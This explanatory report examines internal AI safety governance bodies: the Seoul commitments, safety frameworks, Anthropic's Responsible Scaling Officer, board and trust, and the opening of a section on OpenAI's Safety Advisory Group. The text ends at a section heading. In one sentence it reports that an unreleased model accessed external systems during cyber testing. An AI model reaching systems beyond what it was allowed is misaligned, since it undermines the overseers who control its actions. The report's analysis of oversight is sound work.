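# Internal safety governance bodies at frontier AI companies: what authority they have and what outsiders can verify

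## What companies promised in Seoul, and how to tell one kind of authority from another

Internal safety governance bodies are the officers, committees and councils that an AI company assigns to help judge whether a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. They matter most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Companies create these bodies and can usually reshape or dissolve them, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' own documents.

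The closest thing to a common promise about such bodies is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. These are voluntary pledges by companies, separate from the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union signed the same day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Britain had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gave them a list of policies to consider.

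### The text on accountability

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the first five paragraphs, companies promise to assess risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, plan safeguards, decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in all of this.

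Paragraph VI, the only one under the second of three "outcomes", covers internal accountability. Companies undertake to keep to the first five paragraphs, in part by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The paragraph does not require a company to have a safety committee or a responsible officer, to involve its board, or to give anyone a veto. One employee with a job description and a budget could arguably satisfy the wording. The UK government's press release summarised the pledge as "accountable governance structures", which is no more specific.

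Paragraph IV is stricter. Companies promise to develop and deploy a model further only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain once safeguards are in place. In the extreme, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. Someone inside the company has to make that assessment, but the text doesn't specify who, what evidence they need or whether anyone may overrule them.

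In the last two paragraphs, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, including paragraph VI, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Finally, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their own policies, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

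Companies may not fully keep their voluntary pledges. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a substantial limitation. Four more companies joined in February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

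All the original signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. At the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Signatories (* joined in February 2025) |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI |
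| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing AI governance practices), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had not published one | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

### Safety frameworks and the road to a release

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

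METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but METR counts "intentions to implement" oversight, so a framework can count even if it commits the company to little. The industry's own guidance on accountability is also loose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, holds that frameworks "should define clear" thresholds. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Forum says only that they "may list" the company's internal compliance measures, "to the extent feasible", though it does ask companies to specify their oversight mechanisms, "as appropriate".

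Companies differ in the details, but a release decision typically goes something like this:

1. Evaluators test what the model can do in the dangerous areas. They try to draw out its full ability, since a model that performs badly on a lazy test may do much better for a determined user.
2. Staff write a report on those capabilities and on the safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access and protection of the weights.
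3. An internal group reviews the report. At OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes, reviewers may recommend anything from approval to more testing or stronger protections.
4. One or more senior people decide.
5. The company notifies its board, or a committee of the board, which may or may not have a say of its own.
6. The company publishes some account of the tests and safeguards, often as a "system card" that accompanies the model.

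Frameworks once gave the impression that a company would pause almost automatically if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. That impression has weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and introduced regular risk reports that explain its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, regard the reports as a gain in transparency, though outsiders must still largely take the company's word for what they say. They also point out that the old commitment always had an escape clause. Still, the more a framework relies on judgement instead of fixed rules, the more it matters who makes the judgement.

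### Five kinds of authority

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two sentences from OpenAI's framework that describe several kinds of authority. A group of staff leaders makes recommendations, company leadership "can approve or reject" them, and a board committee "provides oversight". The assessors gave OpenAI 75% for telling the public what its governance structure looks like. That score covers only disclosure, so readers still have to work out what each body could do if they disagreed.

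Advisory power is the right to recommend a course of action that someone else may reject. A surveyor who advises against buying a damp house has advisory power, because the buyer can still buy it. Decision power is the right to settle the matter, which here means deciding whether a company trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. A head teacher who decides whether a school will open in snow has decision power, even if many others gave their opinions first.

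A consent right and stopping power are easy to confuse, since either can block a release. Under a consent right, a decision cannot take effect until the body approves it, just as a jointly owned house cannot be sold without both owners' signatures. Stopping power is the right to delay or halt a release, or to reverse a decision already taken. A lifeguard has this kind of power, since swimmers can get in without permission but must get out when the whistle blows. If the body does nothing, a decision that needs its consent cannot take effect, but one that it can only stop goes ahead.

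Oversight is the right to receive information, ask questions and review decisions. A school inspector who sits in on lessons and reads the accounts exercises oversight, whether or not they can also close the school. OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, that its board committee has "the authority to delay a release". Someone who had read only the two sentences in the framework would have concluded that the committee had only oversight.

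Practice can blur these lines. Take an adviser whose advice nobody has ever refused. On paper this is advisory power. In effect it might be more, and economists have a standard way to think about the difference. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate must pick one of several projects, and at first neither knows what any of them is worth. The boss studies the question and learns the answer with probability *E*; the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed boss picks their own favourite. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The boss's expected payoff is

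*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the boss's gain from their own favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that gain they can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of studying. The middle term is the interesting one. With probability (1 − *E*)·*e* the subordinate's choice prevails, although the subordinate has no right to decide anything. Suppose the subordinate is informed 90% of the time. If the boss is informed 80% of the time, the subordinate controls 18% of decisions. If the boss is busy or rushed and *E* falls to 20%, the figure is 72%. Overload and urgency are both on Aghion and Tirole's list of things that shift control downwards.

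A safety adviser whose recommendations have always been accepted may be the person who really decides. But an adviser who has learnt to recommend only what the chief executive will accept would have the same record, and so would one who has faced only easy cases. Aghion and Tirole add that, over a long relationship, a superior can build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and stepping in on important ones. In that case, fifty accepted recommendations about small releases would be weak evidence about a big one. Custom can make advice almost binding, as with the British monarch, who by convention accepts what ministers advise, but only if everyone knows the convention and would be shocked to see it broken. Without such a convention, it seems safest to class an adviser who has never been refused as having advisory power, until management gives way on something it clearly wanted and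 the adviser opposed.

### What to ask about any body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up a body to keep its conduct ethical. Most of the paper's examples predate safety frameworks, but the design choices are easy to turn into questions about any safety body.

- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of the substance of a member's decisions. Employees on an internal board have much less protection than that, and senior management or the directors can disband the whole board. External bodies can be fragile too: Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the members it had picked.
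- What must the company tell it, and when? Insiders find things out more easily than outsiders do. Even so, management can send information late, or bury the awkward part in a long document. A right to ask questions is also worth less than a right to be told, since nobody asks about a test they have never heard of.
- What happens if it says no? Schuett and colleagues think it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make the decisions of an internal board of employees legally binding. An external board can have a contract, but the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores it is liability for breach. Directors are in a different position, because a board of directors can replace senior executives. A refusal from a committee of directors therefore has something behind it that a refusal from a staff group lacks.
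- Can management go round it? Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board on them first. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Management could also take quieter routes, such as classing a new model as a minor update or amending the framework.
- What staff, time and money does it have? Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram and was the only ethics board the three authors knew of with binding powers, had $20 million a year, with funding paid into a trust several years ahead. Axon's board had two official meetings a year. A body that cannot run or commission tests has to take other people's results on trust, which puts it in the place of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss.

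Schuett and colleagues think that, even with good answers on paper, most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission.

### A test case

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday its evaluators report that the model has probably crossed a capability threshold. The safeguards that the company's framework requires above that threshold are incomplete. The chief executive has read the report and wants to proceed.

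The case is invented, but companies do face similar situations. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI chose to pause, but the chief executive in the test case would rather not, so the outcome depends on which power the safety body holds.

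| The body's power | If it objects on Tuesday | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory power | The chief executive can launch anyway | The launch goes ahead |
| Decision power | No launch | No launch until it decides |
| Consent right | No launch | No launch |
| Stopping power | The launch halts, for as long as the body's rules allow | The launch goes ahead |
| Oversight without stopping power | The chief executive has to answer questions and can launch anyway | The launch goes ahead |

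Decision power and a consent right look alike in the table because in this case the body wants to say no. If the body wanted a limited release to a few trusted customers instead, it could order one with decision power but could only accept or refuse management's proposals with a consent right.

The two-day deadline is a bigger problem for a committee with stopping power than for a body with a consent right. The committee has to hear about the report, meet and act before Thursday. If the company's rules let management inform it afterwards, it can at best withdraw a model that people are already using. A release can't go ahead without the approval of a body with a consent right, but that body will come under pressure to approve something it has had little time to read.

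Because the evaluators' finding includes the word "probably", somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that person may matter as much as whoever approves the launch. Anthropic gave a version of this problem as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2026. Williams and Freund report its argument that declaring a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. In the test case, a chief executive with the final say on the evaluators' finding could rule that the model falls just short of the threshold and launch on Thursday without overruling anyone's objection to the release. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments would do little to prevent this, since it relies on the company's own assessment of the risk.

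## An officer who decides with the chief executive: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust

Anthropic's main internal safety body is one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSO and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide together whether the company has assessed its risks well enough and what this means for its models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is outside management, has the right to elect most of the board of directors. On most questions, the directors and trustees hear about a decision after the RSO and chief executive have made it.

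### The officer's six duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who may have others. The six carry quite different kinds of authority.

| The RSO's duty | The authority that comes with it |
|---|---|
| Proposing updates to the policy | Advisory power, since the board decides |
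| Approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model | A consent right, on the natural reading |
| Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy | Oversight, with no stated right to block a contract |
| Overseeing how staff carry out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources | Oversight, with no stated budget of the RSO's own |
| Receiving and addressing reports of possible breaches | Oversight, with a duty to act on what turns up |
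| Making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Decision power |

Only the second duty could hold up a launch, but the policy doesn't define "relevant". A new flagship model surely counts. It's less clear whether a modest update or opening an existing model to a new group of customers would count.

The duty to interpret the policy may matter just as much. A recent example is the capability threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic treats as met, roughly, if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, in a filing for its stock market flotation, it disclosed that it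 had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first judgement is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

Some of Anthropic's obligations depend on the difference. The RSP has special rules for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. For instance, if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full report. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it's arguable whether these rules apply yet. The RSO decides such questions of interpretation.

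Well-informed people can disagree about such judgments. METR's evaluators had extensive access to non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

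Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the officer, so readers can't confirm from it that Kaplan still has the job.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

A Risk Report is Anthropic's account of how dangerous its models are, what it is doing about the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify whatever risk remains. Anthropic lays down this procedure:

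1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic will "usually" also ask trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The report goes to the chief executive and the RSO, along with the internal criticism and any outside comments that are available. These two approve the report. They also make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
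4. The chief executive and the RSO promptly share their decisions, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the LTBT.
5. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its competitors, the board and the LTBT must approve the report as well.

The best feature of this procedure is probably that directors and trustees should receive the report together with the objections of staff who find it too reassuring. A day of hurried comments would arguably satisfy the current procedure, which would be stronger if it gave critics a minimum amount of time or required the drafters to answer them.

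Anthropic must also give the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to other staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full report to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic restricted access because it considered some information too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. The full report still reaches many people who could object, and any of them may notice if the public version leaves out something important.

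The larger weakness is that the five steps above apply to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and not with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the five steps are set out for Risk Reports. A launch between two reports depends on the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions, which the policy describes in much less detail. For models that only staff use, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment. The RSP also requires each Risk Report to look back at decisions to deploy certain high-risk models internally since the last report and discuss whether they still seem reasonable, which is useful for learning from mistakes but comes too late to prevent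 them.

### What the directors and trustees must approve

Under the RSP, only the chief executive and the RSO sign off on most of Anthropic's riskiest decisions.

| Matter | The board | The LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Hears after approval | Hears after approval |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Must approve | Must approve |
| The choice of external reviewers | Gives its view | Must approve |
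| An extra external review of a Risk Report | Has no stated right to one | Can require one |
| A change to the RSP | Must approve | Gives its view |
| Plans and developments related to Risk Reports | Has no stated right to regular briefings | Gets regular briefings |
| Reports of possible breaches of the policy | Gets quarterly updates | Has no stated right to updates |

If a rival already sells a model that would be just as much help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic might argue that its own launch adds little to the danger, even if the danger is large. The RSP calls this "marginal risk analysis". The argument is tempting for any company in a race, and if every company accepts it from itself, the industry can end up with a level of risk that none of them would have chosen. So it makes sense not to let the two people under most pressure to launch decide whether to accept it.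 If Anthropic uses the argument, the Risk Report must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

However, the consent right applies only if the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision. By default, the RSO appears to judge whether it does, as with other questions of interpretation. The chief executive and the RSO could also justify a launch mainly by its benefits and mention competitors only briefly. The directors and trustees would still read the report afterwards and could object that they should have had a vote, but the model might already be on sale by then.

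The trust's say over external reviewers is narrower but clearer. Managers who could pick their own reviewers would have a reason to pick lenient ones. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, so this problem remains, but the trustees must approve them, which lets someone outside management reject a choice.

All of these rights share a weakness, because the board can change the RSP after consulting the LTBT and doesn't need its consent. In principle, the directors could vote to remove the trust's right to approve a Risk Report even if all the trustees objected. The trust's power over who sits on the board should deter them.

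### The trust's power over the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It decided early on that this legal form wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it doesn't make directors accountable to anyone other than shareholders, a gap the trust is meant to fill.

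The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third, enough for a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust has the right to elect four.

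The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but in early October 2026 its directors held three of the six filled seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out who held each one. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So the trust's three directors could all have opposed him and still lost to his casting vote, because the trust had not filled its fourth seat.

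The trust is supposed to have five trustees, and in October it had four. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them as:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
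- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

The remaining seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees are independent of management and own no shares in the company, which protects against one kind of conflict of interest. But Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go from overseeing management to joining it, and future trustees may have that possibility in mind.

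Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops wrote, and loops suspected it would let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

Anthropic then went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, confirms that the LTBT can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also shows that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. New investors therefore have little chance of forcing out management, whether cautious or reckless, so removing a reckless management is left to the trust.

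Sources disagree about how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says it can stop company decisions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he says seems "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The RSP supports a reading between these two. The trustees can refuse to approve certain Risk Reports and reviewers, but they have no general right to stop a launch. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major actions, such as, in an example from loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In that case, loops supposes, the trustees would respond through the directors they had elected.

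The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October as Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that belong to the trust. The committee might become important, but the RSP gives it no separate role in approving anything.

### How the job changed between 2023 and 2026

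When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it planned to have the board approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. This proved impractical because the best tests kept changing. In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the plan and asked its staff to argue that each model was still well short of the relevant thresholds. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties and introduced internal criticism of the assessments. Anthropic presented the new version as more flexible, while keeping its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

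Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy, when McCandlish was RSO, and found several lapses. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that staff finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and said it would track its compliance better. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this list, though it was reviewing itself.

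The biggest change to the RSO's job came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under version 2, the chief executive and the RSO had to decide whether a model had reached a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards met the standard for it. These questions were fairly specific, but neither was easy. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one threshold for automated research had come to require assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Still, someone who disagreed with a decision could point to the standard. Under version 3, the two of them also have to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Thoughtful people could disagree widely about that, and it would be hard for anyone to show that the RSO had got it wrong.

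Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That seems right, but a fixed rule would have let an RSO refuse the chief executive by pointing to the policy. An RSO who has to rely on their own judgement can more easily lose the argument.

Since then Anthropic has given the trust a little more power. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the LTBT its regular briefings, its right to ask for an external review and its say over who conducts one. Earlier that month, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The company has rewritten the threshold for automated research twice since February, in April and in July, and declared in November that it had met it. Anthropic described the April rewording as a clarification and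 said the July one addressed problems that had come up in discussion, and the definition does seem hard to get right. But under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes and also have to apply the revised threshold.

### May 2025: stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards into effect. These were measures to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse. They were required once a model reached a set threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

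Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had the capability. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at level 2. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the RSO, by then Kaplan, had the authority to make the final determination.

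Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, so uncertainty about Opus 4 led to stronger protection, as intended. If staff had instead needed to prove that the model was dangerous, the same evidence could have led to a launch with weaker protection.

The choice was easier because Anthropic had prepared for it, publishing an outline of the safeguards seven months earlier. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets access, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for anything they miss, and a quick response to new "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). By the launch, the new safeguards were ready to switch on. Kaplan and Amodei accepted some cost and inconvenience for customers, but they didn't have to choose between safety and the launch,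 and there is no public sign that they disagreed. The episode is therefore decent evidence that the RSO and chief executive will apply costly safeguards to a doubtful case, but weak evidence about whether an RSO could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect and relaxed the level 3 security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only attacks by "highly sophisticated" insiders under the control of a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under state control. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological and similar weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing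 a model.

The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published the change. But a company about to certify that it meets a standard has an incentive to adjust the standard, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so because the standard needed correcting or because the change was convenient.

Anthropic made a costlier choice in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied only to releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from the same month, Amodei still calls pausing AI development itself "infeasible and undesirable". The decision makes it more believable that Anthropic will at least sometimes put safety before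 revenue. It is less informative about the RSO, because a chief executive who wants to hold a model back doesn't need an officer to stop him from releasing it.

### The test case at Anthropic

In the test case, the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday despite Tuesday's warning from the evaluators and the incomplete safeguards.

Under the 2025 policy, the missing safeguards would have been a serious obstacle by themselves. Now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, much more depends on the people involved. Anthropic still has plans for each threshold, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make known biological weapons. But it presents the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them alone. The exception is that if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence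 that no competitor is close to one, it must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A chief executive in a close race could say that this requirement doesn't apply.

So on Tuesday evening the RSO has to decide whether to approve the launch. Four things might happen.

If the RSO approves, the launch goes ahead. The directors and trustees have no vote, and they may not hear about the dispute before Thursday, because the policy requires prompt notice to them only after a Risk Report is approved. If the RSO also ruled that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have even less to explain.

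If the RSO refuses to approve a launch, then on the natural reading of the policy it does not go ahead. The chief executive can propose a smaller release, such as one to a few trusted customers, or wait for the safeguards. He can also pressure the RSO, and the policy gives the RSO little protection against that.

**If the RSO needs more time**, there should again be no launch, though it takes courage for one person to keep several thousand colleagues waiting.

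If the chief executive argues that a competitor has already released something just as dangerous, the board and the LTBT should have a consent right. It's hard to imagine either reading and approving a full Risk Report in two days. But the policy requires them to approve "the Risk Report", and a launch between two reports might not have one. The sensible reading is that Anthropic must prepare a report and wait. A determined chief executive could read the clause more literally, publish only the shorter analysis of the individual model, and ask for approval when the next report is due. The RSO would have to decide which reading is correct.

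The trust's strongest power is to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that could not happen by Thursday. An external review would be no quicker, because Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment. These powers matter mainly because the chief executive knows about them in advance. If he expects a launch in December to lose him his job in January, he may decide against it himself. That depends on the trustees finding out what happened and being willing to act on it.

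### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, who make the ultimate determination together. It can be read in at least three ways. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block, because a determination by "the CEO and RSO" isn't one by the chief executive alone. A second is that they are supposed to reach a joint view, and a lasting disagreement would go to the board, as serious disagreements among executives often do. A third is that the RSO, as "a designated member of staff", works for the chief executive and must eventually give way. Nobody outside Anthropic can be confident that the company would follow the first reading in a serious disagreement.

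The policy also doesn't specify who designates the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. This may be the most important gap. If the RSO refused to approve a launch, the chief executive could appoint a new RSO the next day who approved it, and every step would arguably comply with the RSP. The duty to share decisions with the board and the LTBT begins only once the chief executive and the RSO have approved a Risk Report, so a refusal doesn't trigger it. The directors' first formal notice might be of the second RSO's approval.

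This would be hard to keep quiet. The former RSO could call a director, the trustees get regular briefings, and staff would talk. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and it may have unpublished rules about the post. Still, Anthropic could easily amend the RSP to say that only the board can remove the RSO, and to require the RSO to tell the board and the LTBT about any refusal. It is hard to explain why it has done neither if it wants outsiders to treat the RSO's approval as an independent check.

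### A co-founder checking his own work

The obvious objection to giving this job to someone like Kaplan is that, as chief science officer, he had a large part in building the models whose risks he had to judge. Even an honest person may find it hard to see the flaws in something they have spent years on. As a co-founder, he presumably also has a large financial stake in the company and many years of friendship with the chief executive. He is one of the seven people who together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

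Anthropic applies this reasoning to external reviewers. It bars them if they or their superiors have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. It has no such rule for the RSO, although the RSO's approval matters much more.

The reply is that an independent RSO might be easy to ignore. The RSO has to understand the evaluations well enough to notice when they are misleading, and has to hear about problems before they are written up in polished reports. An officer who can't do this has little more than formal authority. The RSO must also be able to tell a powerful chief executive that a lucrative launch has to wait, and then go on working with him. A co-founder can do this without worrying much about his career. It's hard to imagine a compliance manager three levels down doing the same, even if their job description allowed it.

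Both arguments are good, but the objection is about whether the RSO will want to refuse, while the reply is about whether a refusal would stand. A co-founder seems well placed to make a refusal stand but may be less likely to see the need for one. The internal critics help somewhat, since they give the RSO reasons to doubt a report he might otherwise like. The LTBT could help more if it had to approve ordinary Risk Reports too, though its current members are mostly experts in fields other than AI and would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

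Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, who is a co-founder, staff must be able to take it to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who complained from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all such reports.

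The reply is also awkward for Anthropic. If the RSO can stand up to the chief executive because he is a co-founder, then very little of his authority comes from the post itself. Anthropic could one day give the job to an able manager with no founder's votes and no protection against dismissal. The six written duties would be the same, but a refusal would be much less likely to stand.

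## A group that advises: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI gives a similar job to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG reviews the evidence on how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to management. Management can reject the recommendation or decide without one, so the SAG's power over releases is advisory, though it settles a few technical questions itself.

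### Who sits on the group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the SAG's rules, mostly in Appendix B, which covers decision-making. "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the SAG's members and chair. The framework defines that term as the chief executive, currently Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate too. The chair makes any final decision that the SAG needs, so if the members disagree, the chair decides what the group advises.

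The framework doesn't name the members, state how many there are, or require any of them to be independent of the teams that build or sell the models. It also has no rule on removing a member, but leadership has little need for one because it can wait for an unwanted member's one-year term to end.

### What the group reads, and what it can settle

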